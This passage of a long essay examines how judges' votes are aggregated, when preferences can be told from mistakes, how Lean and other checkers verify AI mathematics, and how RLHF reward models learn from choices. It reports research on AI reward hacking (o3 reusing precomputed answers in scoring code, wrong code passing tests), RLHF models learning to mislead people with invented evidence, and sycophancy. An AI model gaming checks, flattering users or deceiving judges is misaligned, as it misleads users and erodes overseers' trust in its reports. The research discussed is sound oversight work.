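In Model 1, voting helps. The probability that a majority of 11 judges is right is the sum of C(11, m) × 0.6ᵐ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵐ for m from 6 to 11, which is about 75%. With 101 judges it is about 98%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, adding judges makes the majority less reliable. A majority of 11 is then right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out this mathematics in the eighteenth century.

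Even if judges are right 60% of the time on average, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single judge. Suppose half the proofs are easy and each judge is right about them 90% of the time, while the other half contain a tempting mistake and each judge is right about them only 30% of the time. A majority of 11 judges is almost always right about the easy proofs, but it is right about the others only 8% of the time. Overall it is right 54% of the time, which is worse than the 60% we would get from one judge.

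Voting also doesn't correct errors that all the judges share. Suppose there is a 40% chance that every judge is wrong about a proof and a 60% chance that none is. Each judge is then right 60% of the time, and so is the majority, however many judges vote.

In Model 2, the same arithmetic gives a panel of 11 a 75% chance of reporting the larger group's taste. Adding judges raises that chance, but the verdict will still be wrong by the standards of 40% of the population. An editor who can print only one proof may have good reason to let the majority choose. But she would be using the vote to divide influence fairly, and if she had the space, she could serve everyone better by printing two proofs.

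### Whether behaviour can separate preferences from mistakes

Asking judges again, giving them more items and instructing them all produce more behaviour to observe. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, no amount of behaviour can distinguish what a person wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it.

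They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores how much she wants each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases. Her behaviour is p(R). They assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces the behaviour we observed, so her behaviour doesn't rule out any set of wants.

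A reader who accepts argument C, the one that checks five cases, may want valid proofs and mistake C for one. She may instead want short arguments, in which case she has made no mistake. Or she may want to reject C but always do the opposite of what she wants.

Scientists usually handle such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both p and R, and argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help here. Some absurd explanations are very short. The reader might want nothing and happen to act as she does, or she might want, in each situation, exactly the action she takes. A program for either needs little beyond a description of her behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter, because every explanation has to produce that behaviour. We can also take a sensible pair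 (p, R), reverse all the wants in R, and have the planner p pursue the opposite of what she wants. This produces the same behaviour, with a program about as short.

They then conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, partly because it must specify the size of every bias. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and seem to affect it more for chocolate than for wine, so a full explanation would have to include that difference. Their other reasons are that people disagree about what counts as rational and that nobody has found a simple method in thousands of years of trying.

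Critics reply that the sensible explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest, since human behaviour is complicated too. If brains contain something like goals and ways of pursuing them, describing those may take less space than describing the behaviour directly. They also think the argument proves too much, because one could equally "explain" the history of the universe with a law that just lists everything that happens. These are good objections to the conjecture, but they are less effective against the reversed explanation. The sensible one might be a couple of minus signs shorter, which is weak evidence that someone loves valid proofs rather than hates them.

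So some further assumption seems necessary, but even a weak one may help a lot. For example, we could assume that people usually get closer to what they want. This resembles the assumption in cultural consensus theory that rules out the negative roots. Passonneau and Carpenter likewise note that if too many judges are adversarial, Dawid and Skene's model can't separate true answers from lies.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's gap between is and ought. The fit is slightly awkward, because what a person wants is a fact about her, even if her behaviour doesn't reveal it.

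### Adding assumptions

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases with few assumptions. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She probably misjudged the time and did not want to miss the deadline, but a program that allows only for random errors can't distinguish the two explanations.

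One study tested programs on simulated agents that moved around small grids with built-in biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The programs assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar tasks. They also assumed either that it plans fairly well or that its goals on some of the tasks are known. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network that learned the bias planned only approximately, which lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. A better network might reduce that loss, but it would still need the assumptions.

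If a proof assistant has checked some of the proofs, we can compare a judge's verdicts on their validity with the right answers and estimate her error rates, as long as she was trying to report validity. For elegance, we have mainly her own reactions, though we can give more weight to considered ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses a standard of rationality that allows for mistakes and counts decisions as stronger evidence when people have deliberated longer.

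How much we can learn depends on what we assume. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to choose well. If we assume only that she will eventually do about as well as the best choices would have done, we can identify her favourite option in each situation, but in general we learn nothing about how she ranks the others. We can estimate that ranking if we assume that she picks better options more often, according to a specific formula. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that, for people whose preferences change as a reward gets nearer, even knowing the type of bias may not remove all the ambiguity.

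Sometimes an observer can learn more by intervening. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, and an AI system that sees only the choices. Suppose the user notices only three-quarters of the successes. An option that works 80% of the time then seems to him to work 60% of the time. However long the system watches, he will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose options really do succeed three-quarters as often.

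The system could instead make one option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives it up, while a user with strong confirmation bias who already trusts the option explains the failures away and keeps choosing it, so the system can tell them apart. But this doesn't identify a user who overlooks successes, because he sees every failure just as an unbiased user does. Teaching and argument are limited in a similar way when used to test whether judges are mistaken, because they can reveal a mistake only if they address its cause.

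### Keeping every label

People who build data sets for machine learning have often collected several labels for each item and kept only one "gold" label, usually the majority's. In Model 1, this loses little except information about how confident to be in the label, but in Model 2 it discards the preferences of 40% of the judges as noise.

Reward models usually give each response a single score, but some recent ones are designed to preserve the variety in people's judgements. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, cite agreement of only about 63% between annotators on a well-known set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model that produces many possible scores for the same response, so that the spread of scores represents the range of human judgements. If people fall into two camps, the scores can form two clusters, whereas an average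 would lie between the camps and suit neither. When Wang and colleagues compared the scores with repeated human annotations, the scores were more likely to form several clusters where annotators disagreed more.

However, the clusters don't show why people disagree. Half the annotators may dislike a response because it is blunt, or because they have missed the fact that makes it correct. The model predicts a range of scores for each response but not which annotators would give which score, so it can't link a person's score on one response to their score on another.

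To find the reasons behind people's choices, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, analysed 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people choose between the answers of two AI models. They selected creative or everyday requests that don't require technical accuracy. Users had picked a winner in 78.8% of the comparisons, but when two annotators reviewed a sample of 50, they found both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases. This is what we would expect if much of the disagreement comes from taste.

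Jia and colleagues then had GPT-4o suggest criteria that would favour each answer. When they sorted the criteria into two clusters by meaning, the clusters had almost no relation to which answers had won. Some users preferred detail, for example, and others preferred brevity. The clustering result is weaker evidence than it looks, because two clusters may only separate broad topics and miss finer differences between winners and losers. The criteria were also GPT-4o's guesses rather than reasons the users gave.

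Their solution is a reward model that takes the criteria as an input, much as g(x, θ) takes θ. When they used it to rank AI models by opposite preferences about length, the two rankings were nearly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.83. Users who want short answers and users who want long ones can therefore each get a ranking based on their own preference instead of the majority's.

This would be the wrong treatment for validity. It would also be wrong to record a proof as "60% valid" because 60 of 100 judges accepted it, unless the number is meant to describe the judges. To find out which treatment is appropriate, researchers need to record who gave each label. If a data set shows only that each of a thousand proofs got 60 yes votes and 40 no votes, researchers can't tell whether the same 40 people voted no every time.

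## Verification when the judge cannot see what is correct

Verification tests an answer without relying on whether the judge finds it convincing. This matters most when she doesn't understand the answer well enough to see whether it is correct. Taking a vote among judges of a proof doesn't solve this problem, because the result depends on what convinced them, however we combine their votes.

### From proof assistants to observed outcomes

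Proof assistants depend least on the judge. In Lean, a popular one, every statement defines a type of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. When someone applies the function, a small program called the kernel checks that the input is a proof of P before accepting the output as a proof of Q. The kernel checks every inference this way.

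People rarely build proof objects by hand. Instead, they or an AI system write short commands such as "use induction", and larger programs turn these into a proof object. A bug in those programs can block a valid proof, but it can't make the kernel accept an invalid one, because the kernel checks the finished object.

A Lean file can still mislead a careless reader if it contains the word "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, or adds a false axiom. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, counts a solution as correct only if the kernel accepts it without "sorry" or other forbidden axioms.

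Executable tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right ones, so nobody's opinion of the code affects the result. But the tests can miss errors on inputs that nobody thought to include. If the tests for a sorting program use only lists without repeated numbers, a program that deletes duplicates but otherwise sorts correctly will pass, and will then lose data when someone sorts a list that has them.

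Comparing a final answer with a known one checks even less of the work. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4, which is right, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. This kind of check also requires someone to know the answer already. Some open problems ask for a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to check. However, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement.

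We can also check a prediction by waiting for the outcome. Whether it rains tomorrow doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the forecaster. But a single outcome is weak evidence about the reasoning behind a prediction, since a patient may recover in spite of a bad treatment. Someone also has to decide what counts as recovery and how long to wait, and the judge's opinions can also influence those decisions.

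### Training on answers that pass

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses checkers like these to train AI models. A developer gives the model a problem and samples, say, eight answers. The checker gives 1 to each answer that passes and 0 to each that fails. Training then makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with new problems.

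One common method scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The score sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer scores +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all eight fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, even if one attempt went wrong only in its last line.

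In *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem by having Lean check individual steps. A step that Lean rejects scores 0. In the simplest version of the formula, any other step scores ln(1 + eᵈ), where d is how much the step reduces the number of goals left to prove. A step that proves one goal scores about 1.31. Starting an induction turns one goal into two, so d = −1, but it still scores about 0.31, because a useful step may create work before it saves any. They report that checking step by step improved the model's accuracy and efficiency.

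Training with verifiable rewards has produced large gains. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that it had raised one model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The rewards came from simple rules that checked the final answer and its format. In formal mathematics, *Formal Conjectures* reports that AI systems now routinely solve over 99% of MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, and that one system resolved nine open Erdős problems on its own.

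It is less clear how far this training extends what models can do. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that, with enough attempts at each problem, the models they tested solved more problems before the training than after it. The training seems to have made those models give good answers more often without enabling them to solve new kinds of problem.

Lean's kernel is almost perfectly accurate, but checkers in general are not, so *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) overstates their reliability when it describes verifiable rewards as "perfectly accurate". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that when it asked OpenAI's o3 to speed up a program, the model sometimes found and returned the answer that the scoring code had already computed. The same year, Yu and colleagues wrote extra tests for SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and found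 345 incorrect repairs that had passed the original tests.

Accepting wrong answers does the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, about 95% of the accepted answers are right. If it is right only 1% of the time, about 17% of the accepted answers are right, so training mostly rewards mistakes.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

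Lean's kernel can establish that a proof fits a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the person who wrote it meant. For example, the claim that n² − 10n + 24 is at least zero for every n in 0, 1, 2 and so on is false, because n = 5 gives 25 − 50 + 24 = −1. But suppose someone enters the claim in Lean using its natural numbers. These include no negative numbers, and subtraction between them stops at zero, so 25 − 50 is 0 and the whole expression is 24. The claim then has a one-line proof, because every natural number is at least zero. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, but the theorem uses Lean's natural-number subtraction instead of the ordinary subtraction the person meant.

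*AIProver* (2026), which presents a system for formalising research papers, includes instructions meant to prevent this. Under these instructions, the AI agents must choose one kind of number at the start, keep subtraction and division consistent with it, and not add hypotheses that make a theorem trivial.

Errors in formal statements have affected research problems too. The mathematician John Baez reports that Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of Erdős problem 480 that relied on an error in the formal statement.

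A formal statement can also match the written problem and still differ from what the author meant. Erdős stated problem 124 in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the problem follows from a known result. Nobody noticed this until the AI system Aristotle solved the easier version in 2025. In a Lean forum discussion of the news, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn and Buzzard, 2025), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London first wanted someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the formal statement.

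Problem 728 was too vague to have one obvious formal version. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) says that Aristotle's first proof settled one reading of it. Forum participants then identified the reading they thought Erdős had intended. Kevin Barreto, who had announced the first proof, used GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to that reading.

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 unfaithful statements. At least 83% of the errors arose in translating problems that were already accurate and explicit, and others came from unstated conventions or mistakes in the source. To catch errors, contributors prove simple facts that should follow from each new definition. They also run automated provers on the statements, because an unexpected proof or disproof usually reveals a mistake. Someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics reviews every contribution. For *FrontierMath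 Erdős*, an author compared each machine-translated statement with the original problem.

A formal proof greatly reduces how much the judge has to understand, but some understanding is still needed. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an 8,513-line formal proof about one Erdős problem. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip nearly all of those lines and concentrate on the final statement and the definitions it uses.

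The judge still has to read the statement, though. Hou, Gukov and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to work through 700 Erdős conjectures, with AI checks in ordinary language followed by human experts. *LeanMarathon* reports that only 6.5% of the 200 candidate solutions the experts graded were "meaningfully correct", and claims that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. A discussion between Myers and Asher (2026) suggests that it closes only part of it. The experts found 137 solutions fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, and Joseph Myers noted that formalisation could help separate these two groups. But only 13 solutions were meaningfully correct, so about 50 of the technically correct ones were not meaningful answers, and Lean's kernel could not have identified them.

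### When the formal proof differs from the written one

A written argument may be wrong even if its formal statement is right and the formal proof is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked ChatGPT to put a flawed argument into Lean. The argument was meant to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead, and Lean accepted the proof.

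When an AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, that proof can differ from the original argument, because Lean doesn't compare the two. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports an example. ChatGPT's draft needed a function that sends different inputs to different outputs, but the function it proposed didn't do that. By the time the mathematicians noticed, Aristotle had already finished a formal proof. They translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had substituted a function that worked.

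Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A lemma in the written paper bounds m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest lemma in the Lean code needs m + 5. The Lean version assumes more, so it doesn't establish the written one. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. There is also good reason to trust the formal statement, because OpenAI took it from *Formal Conjectures* with only superficial changes and so didn't write it to suit its own proof. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with m + 4 derivatives still has to check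 it herself.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

When OpenAI released ten mathematical results in August 2026, it supplied a formal proof in Lean for each, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had given about 4,000 problems. Only about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

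One day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) says that OpenAI also revised 14 others, partly to repair proofs and correct claims. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts. A faithful translation into Lean would have exposed the sign error, but an unfaithful one could have repaired it without anyone noticing.

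Independent checking has been slow. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Reading the manuscripts is not always a practical alternative to Lean. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician says one paper was so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor.

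Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. This would help readers decide how far to trust the unformalised proofs, because when a model rarely succeeds, a larger share of the proofs that pass an imperfect check are wrong.

On 26 October, OpenAI claimed that its model had proved the existence part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory used in physics. It did not release the 1,147-page proof, so outsiders could not check it. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists would first "like to be convinced that it is correct".

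### Helping a judge who has no checker

Many questions have right and wrong answers but no automatic checker. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the company's attempts at the ten First Proof questions are hard to verify without expert review. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five were probably right, but it had to give up one it had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

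Splitting a claim into steps she can follow can help a weaker judge. A reader who can't find the flaw in the argument that all horses are the same color can probably say how many horses stand between the first and last in a row of two. But somebody has to think to ask her. Errors also accumulate across steps. If she judges each step correctly 99% of the time and her errors are independent, she will get through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

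The judge can also have a second model criticise the answer. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to find bugs in code written by AI. On naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

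Criticism is most useful when it points to something the judge can check. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra whether the Navier–Stokes lemma had changed in translation. In under four minutes, it identified the extra derivative and gave page and line numbers they could look up. They had told it which lemma they suspected, so this was easier than searching the whole proof. When an Information Age writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results in the 722 manuscripts, it called the result "a serious hallucination". The model may be right, but a reader who can't follow the proof can't use that label to check.

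Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a third method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models argue for different answers, and a judge decides which was more truthful. Training rewards the winner. Irving and his coauthors hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

Suppose a model gives a false total for 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. The opponent asks for the subtotals of the two halves. If they add up to the false total, at least one must be wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong subtotal and asks for the subtotals of its two halves. After ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge can look it up.

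This works because the opponent can tell which half is wrong. But in a long argument, both models may be unable to find the faulty step, so a dishonest model can win with an argument too complicated to refute. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which an honest model can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, but their result holds only for arguments that are stable in certain ways.

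Experiments with debate are encouraging up to a point. In the 2018 paper "AI Safety via Debate", the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Compared with judging without help, debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for weaker models acting as judges.

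However, these judges only lacked access to information. Most people could identify the digit if they saw the whole image, or answer the questions if they read the story. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak models as judges, debate helped if the judge couldn't see the relevant text, but the results were mixed for questions about mathematics, logic and programming, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. So there is much less evidence that debate can make up for a lack of understanding than for a lack of access. These studies also used models that are now more than two years old, and stronger debaters might be better at explaining the truth or at misleading the judge.

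### Picking the correct proof without running Lean

Ulusan and colleagues tested how well models can judge formal proofs by reading them. Such judgements might help with training, since a model could give credit to a proof that fails only at the end. The researchers collected 250 pairs, each with a correct proof and an incorrect answer. In 200 pairs, Lean had accepted one proof and rejected the other. In the remaining 50, the incorrect answer was Python code instead of a Lean proof.

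Each model saw every pair in both orders and had to choose correctly both times, so tossing a coin would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 59.8%, while GPT-5.2 scored 39.7%. The best of the models that specialise in writing Lean proofs, Gödel-V2-32B, managed only 24.4%. The scores varied a lot with the type of error:

| Model | One detail changed | Misleading comments added | Python instead of Lean | Typical AI mistakes | Long and elaborate |
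|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 52% | 72% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 40% | 38% | 46% | 36% |
| CompassJudger-14B | 28% | 34% | 100% | 12% | 2% |
| Gödel-V2-32B | 8% | 28% | 46% | 18% | 22% |

CompassJudger, a model trained to compare answers, always detected when a proof was in the wrong language but almost never rejected a long, elaborate proof that was wrong. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialised prover, chose correctly 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it was mostly picking the first proof. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that provers judge badly because they are trained to produce correct proofs, not to spot errors.

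Opus 4.5 had the best score, but the comparison may not be fair because it also generated the errors. The table implies that it got 140 of the 250 pairs right, or 56%, so the overall figure of 59.8% seems to leave out some pairs. Newer models may do better, but Lean separates all 200 pairs of Lean proofs correctly, and there was little reason to trust the tested models instead of Lean.

### The answer has to be there already

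Checkers, critics and debates can help a judge find the right answer when it doesn't depend on her preferences. They can also correct mistakes about what a proof contains. But if Nadia and Tom agree about everything in Kelly's proof and still disagree about whether it is elegant, splitting the question into smaller ones won't uncover a fact that shows which of them is wrong. Rewarding models for winning a debate about the proof's elegance would train them to please the judge.

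## Preference learning and what its labels measure

Preference learning deliberately trains a model to produce outputs that its judges prefer. This is reasonable when the judges' preferences determine the right answer, as they do for elegance. But developers also collect people's choices about matters of fact, and they fit models to both kinds of choices in the same way.

### From choices to scores

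In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model first writes two answers to a prompt and a judge picks the better one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, so both may be wrong. Some developers also ask the judge how much better the chosen answer is, but they usually train only on which answer was chosen.

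The next step is to fit a reward model, which gives each answer A a score r(A). The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a judge picks A is 50%. If A is ahead by 1 it is 73%, and if A is ahead by 2 it is 88%. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, write out the training objective, which is to make the sum of −ln P(chosen over rejected) as small as possible across all the comparisons. When many judges have compared the same pair and a share p of them chose A, the best fit is

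r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p))

The difference between two answers' r scores is the logarithm of the odds that a judge picks the first over the second. A single score has no meaning by itself, because adding 5 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The scores also don't measure how much anyone enjoys an answer. If every judge slightly prefers A to B, A's score will be far above B's, because the formula uses how often judges choose A, not how strongly they prefer it.

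The scores also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If 60% of judges choose A over B and 60% choose B over C, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the model predicts that 69% would choose A over C.

Finally, developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the ideal result of this step, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. Best-of-N, a method that takes less compute to set up, generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

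### The same sum for validity and elegance

Suppose judges compare a correct proof with a wrong one that reads better, and only 40% pick the correct one. The correct proof's fitted score minus the wrong proof's is ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41, so the reward model gives the wrong proof the higher score.

More data from the same kind of judge makes this worse. With 100 votes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.81 to −0.01, so a developer could still suspect that the result was due to luck. With 10,000 votes, it runs from −0.45 to −0.37.

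Training then amplifies the judges' mistake. If the language model writes the two proofs equally often before training, it will afterward write the correct one 40% of the time at β = 1, 12% at β = 5 and less than 2% at β = 10.

Suppose both proofs are correct and 60% of judges find proof A more elegant. The difference between the proofs' scores is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ +0.41. A person whose own scores differed by 0.41 would choose A six times out of ten. But if 60% of the judges always choose A and the other 40% always choose B, 0.41 doesn't describe any individual's preference. At β = 5 the model writes A 88% of the time, so the judges who prefer B see it only 12% of the time.

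In the validity case, judges who understood the proofs better would reverse the sign of the +0.41. In the elegance case, every label may be accurate, but it would be a mistake to treat +0.41 as a fact about the proof rather than about this group of judges. A 60–40 vote doesn't by itself show which case it is.

### How often voters pick the correct answer

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 135,634 votes that the model-comparison website LMArena collected from April to July 2025. Users could choose either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to pick out 2,773 prompts with a definite answer from 8,035 mathematical prompts. They then had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash mark both answers to each prompt, and kept the 2,143 pairs on which the two markers agreed.

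Both answers were correct in 67% of these pairs, and exactly one was correct in 23%, or about 490 pairs. Users chose the correct answer 74% of the time, a figure that seems to apply only to those 490 pairs. Some of the other 26% may be ties rather than votes for the wrong answer, and two AI markers can agree and still be wrong. The users' errors tended to involve complicated formulas or precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots, where a reader has to do the working to see which answer is right.

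If we count the whole 26% as votes for the wrong answer, the fitted difference is ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ +1.05 in favour of the correct one. So a reward model trained on these votes would favour correct answers on average. But the average could hide a group of pairs, like the two proofs above, where most users choose the wrong answer. For example, if 90% of users were right about 68% of the pairs and 40% were right about the rest, the overall figure would still be 74%, but the reward would favour the wrong answer on nearly a third of the pairs.

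When both answers were correct, users still picked a winner 56% of the time. Jung and colleagues suspected that style was the reason and had GPT-5.2 label the answers' style. Consistent with this, the two answers in these pairs shared fewer stylistic features than randomly paired answers did. Half the winning answers were concise and 48% were elaborate, so users may well have had different tastes, but we would need the same percentages for the losing answers to know whether either quality helped. Some choices were probably arbitrary, since more than 1,000 prompts were just greetings such as "hi there" and users picked a winner for 79% of those.

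Judges' preference for good writing does no harm when both answers are correct, but it can outweigh correctness when one is wrong. Suppose being correct adds 1 to an answer's score and being well written adds 1.4. A correct but clumsy proof then scores 0.4 less than a polished wrong one, and about 40% of judges choose the correct one. A language model that can't find the correct proof can still gain the 1.4 by writing well.

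### Training that made errors more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an early experiment on this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. People had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. After training with a reward model fitted to earlier human judgements of such arguments, the model was hardly more accurate, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

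The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for actually being correct, its accuracy improved and its remaining errors misled people far less. The flawed reward therefore probably caused these problems, rather than the training method itself.

In a second task, a model wrote programs and people had ten minutes to test them. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9% after training. The researchers had noticed that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests, so instead of using a preference model, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This result is therefore better evidence about weak verification than about preference learning.

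The models were small even for 2024, so we can't infer from the figures how often current systems mislead people. The judges also had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), so many of their mistakes may have come from not reading enough of it, which is a problem of access more than of understanding.

### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users even when their beliefs are false. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

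Shapira and colleagues work out when training on comparisons makes sycophancy worse. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they pair each answer that agrees with the belief with each answer that corrects it, and average the log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing answer. If the average is positive and the Bradley–Terry model fits the judges' choices, agreeing answers get higher scores on average, and light training makes them more common.

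Agreement can win most of the votes even when the reward favours correction. Suppose 60% of judges prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs, but only 1% do in a tenth, perhaps because that answer is absurd. Agreement wins 54% of the votes, but the average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10 ≈ −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

The researchers tested publicly available reward models on factual questions that included a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the error had the higher average score.

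They then had a language model answer the prompts without telling it which side to take, and used best-of-N sampling, which keeps the answer that the reward model scores highest out of N. A larger N produced more sycophantic answers on the prompts where the reward models scored agreement higher, and fewer on the others. The reward models scored correction higher on most prompts, so optimising against human preferences doesn't always make a model less truthful.

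Shapira and colleagues would call a proof checker misspecified if it scored wrong answers above right ones. A reward model that does this may still fit its labels exactly, because judges chose the wrong answers.

They suggest that one cause may be judges who share the user's mistake and pick the answer that matches their own belief. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, as on LMArena. This is only a conjecture. Lambert lists a similar open question, which he credits to the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether one person should write the prompts and another judge the answers. The drawback of using two people is that the second can't easily continue a conversation while it is happening.

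Developers can also subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. But to apply it, a developer has to detect agreement reliably and know which of the users' beliefs are false, and the judges' choices can't supply that knowledge.

### One score for people with different tastes

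Even if no judge makes a mistake, a single score still has to combine their preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity, mood or instructions.

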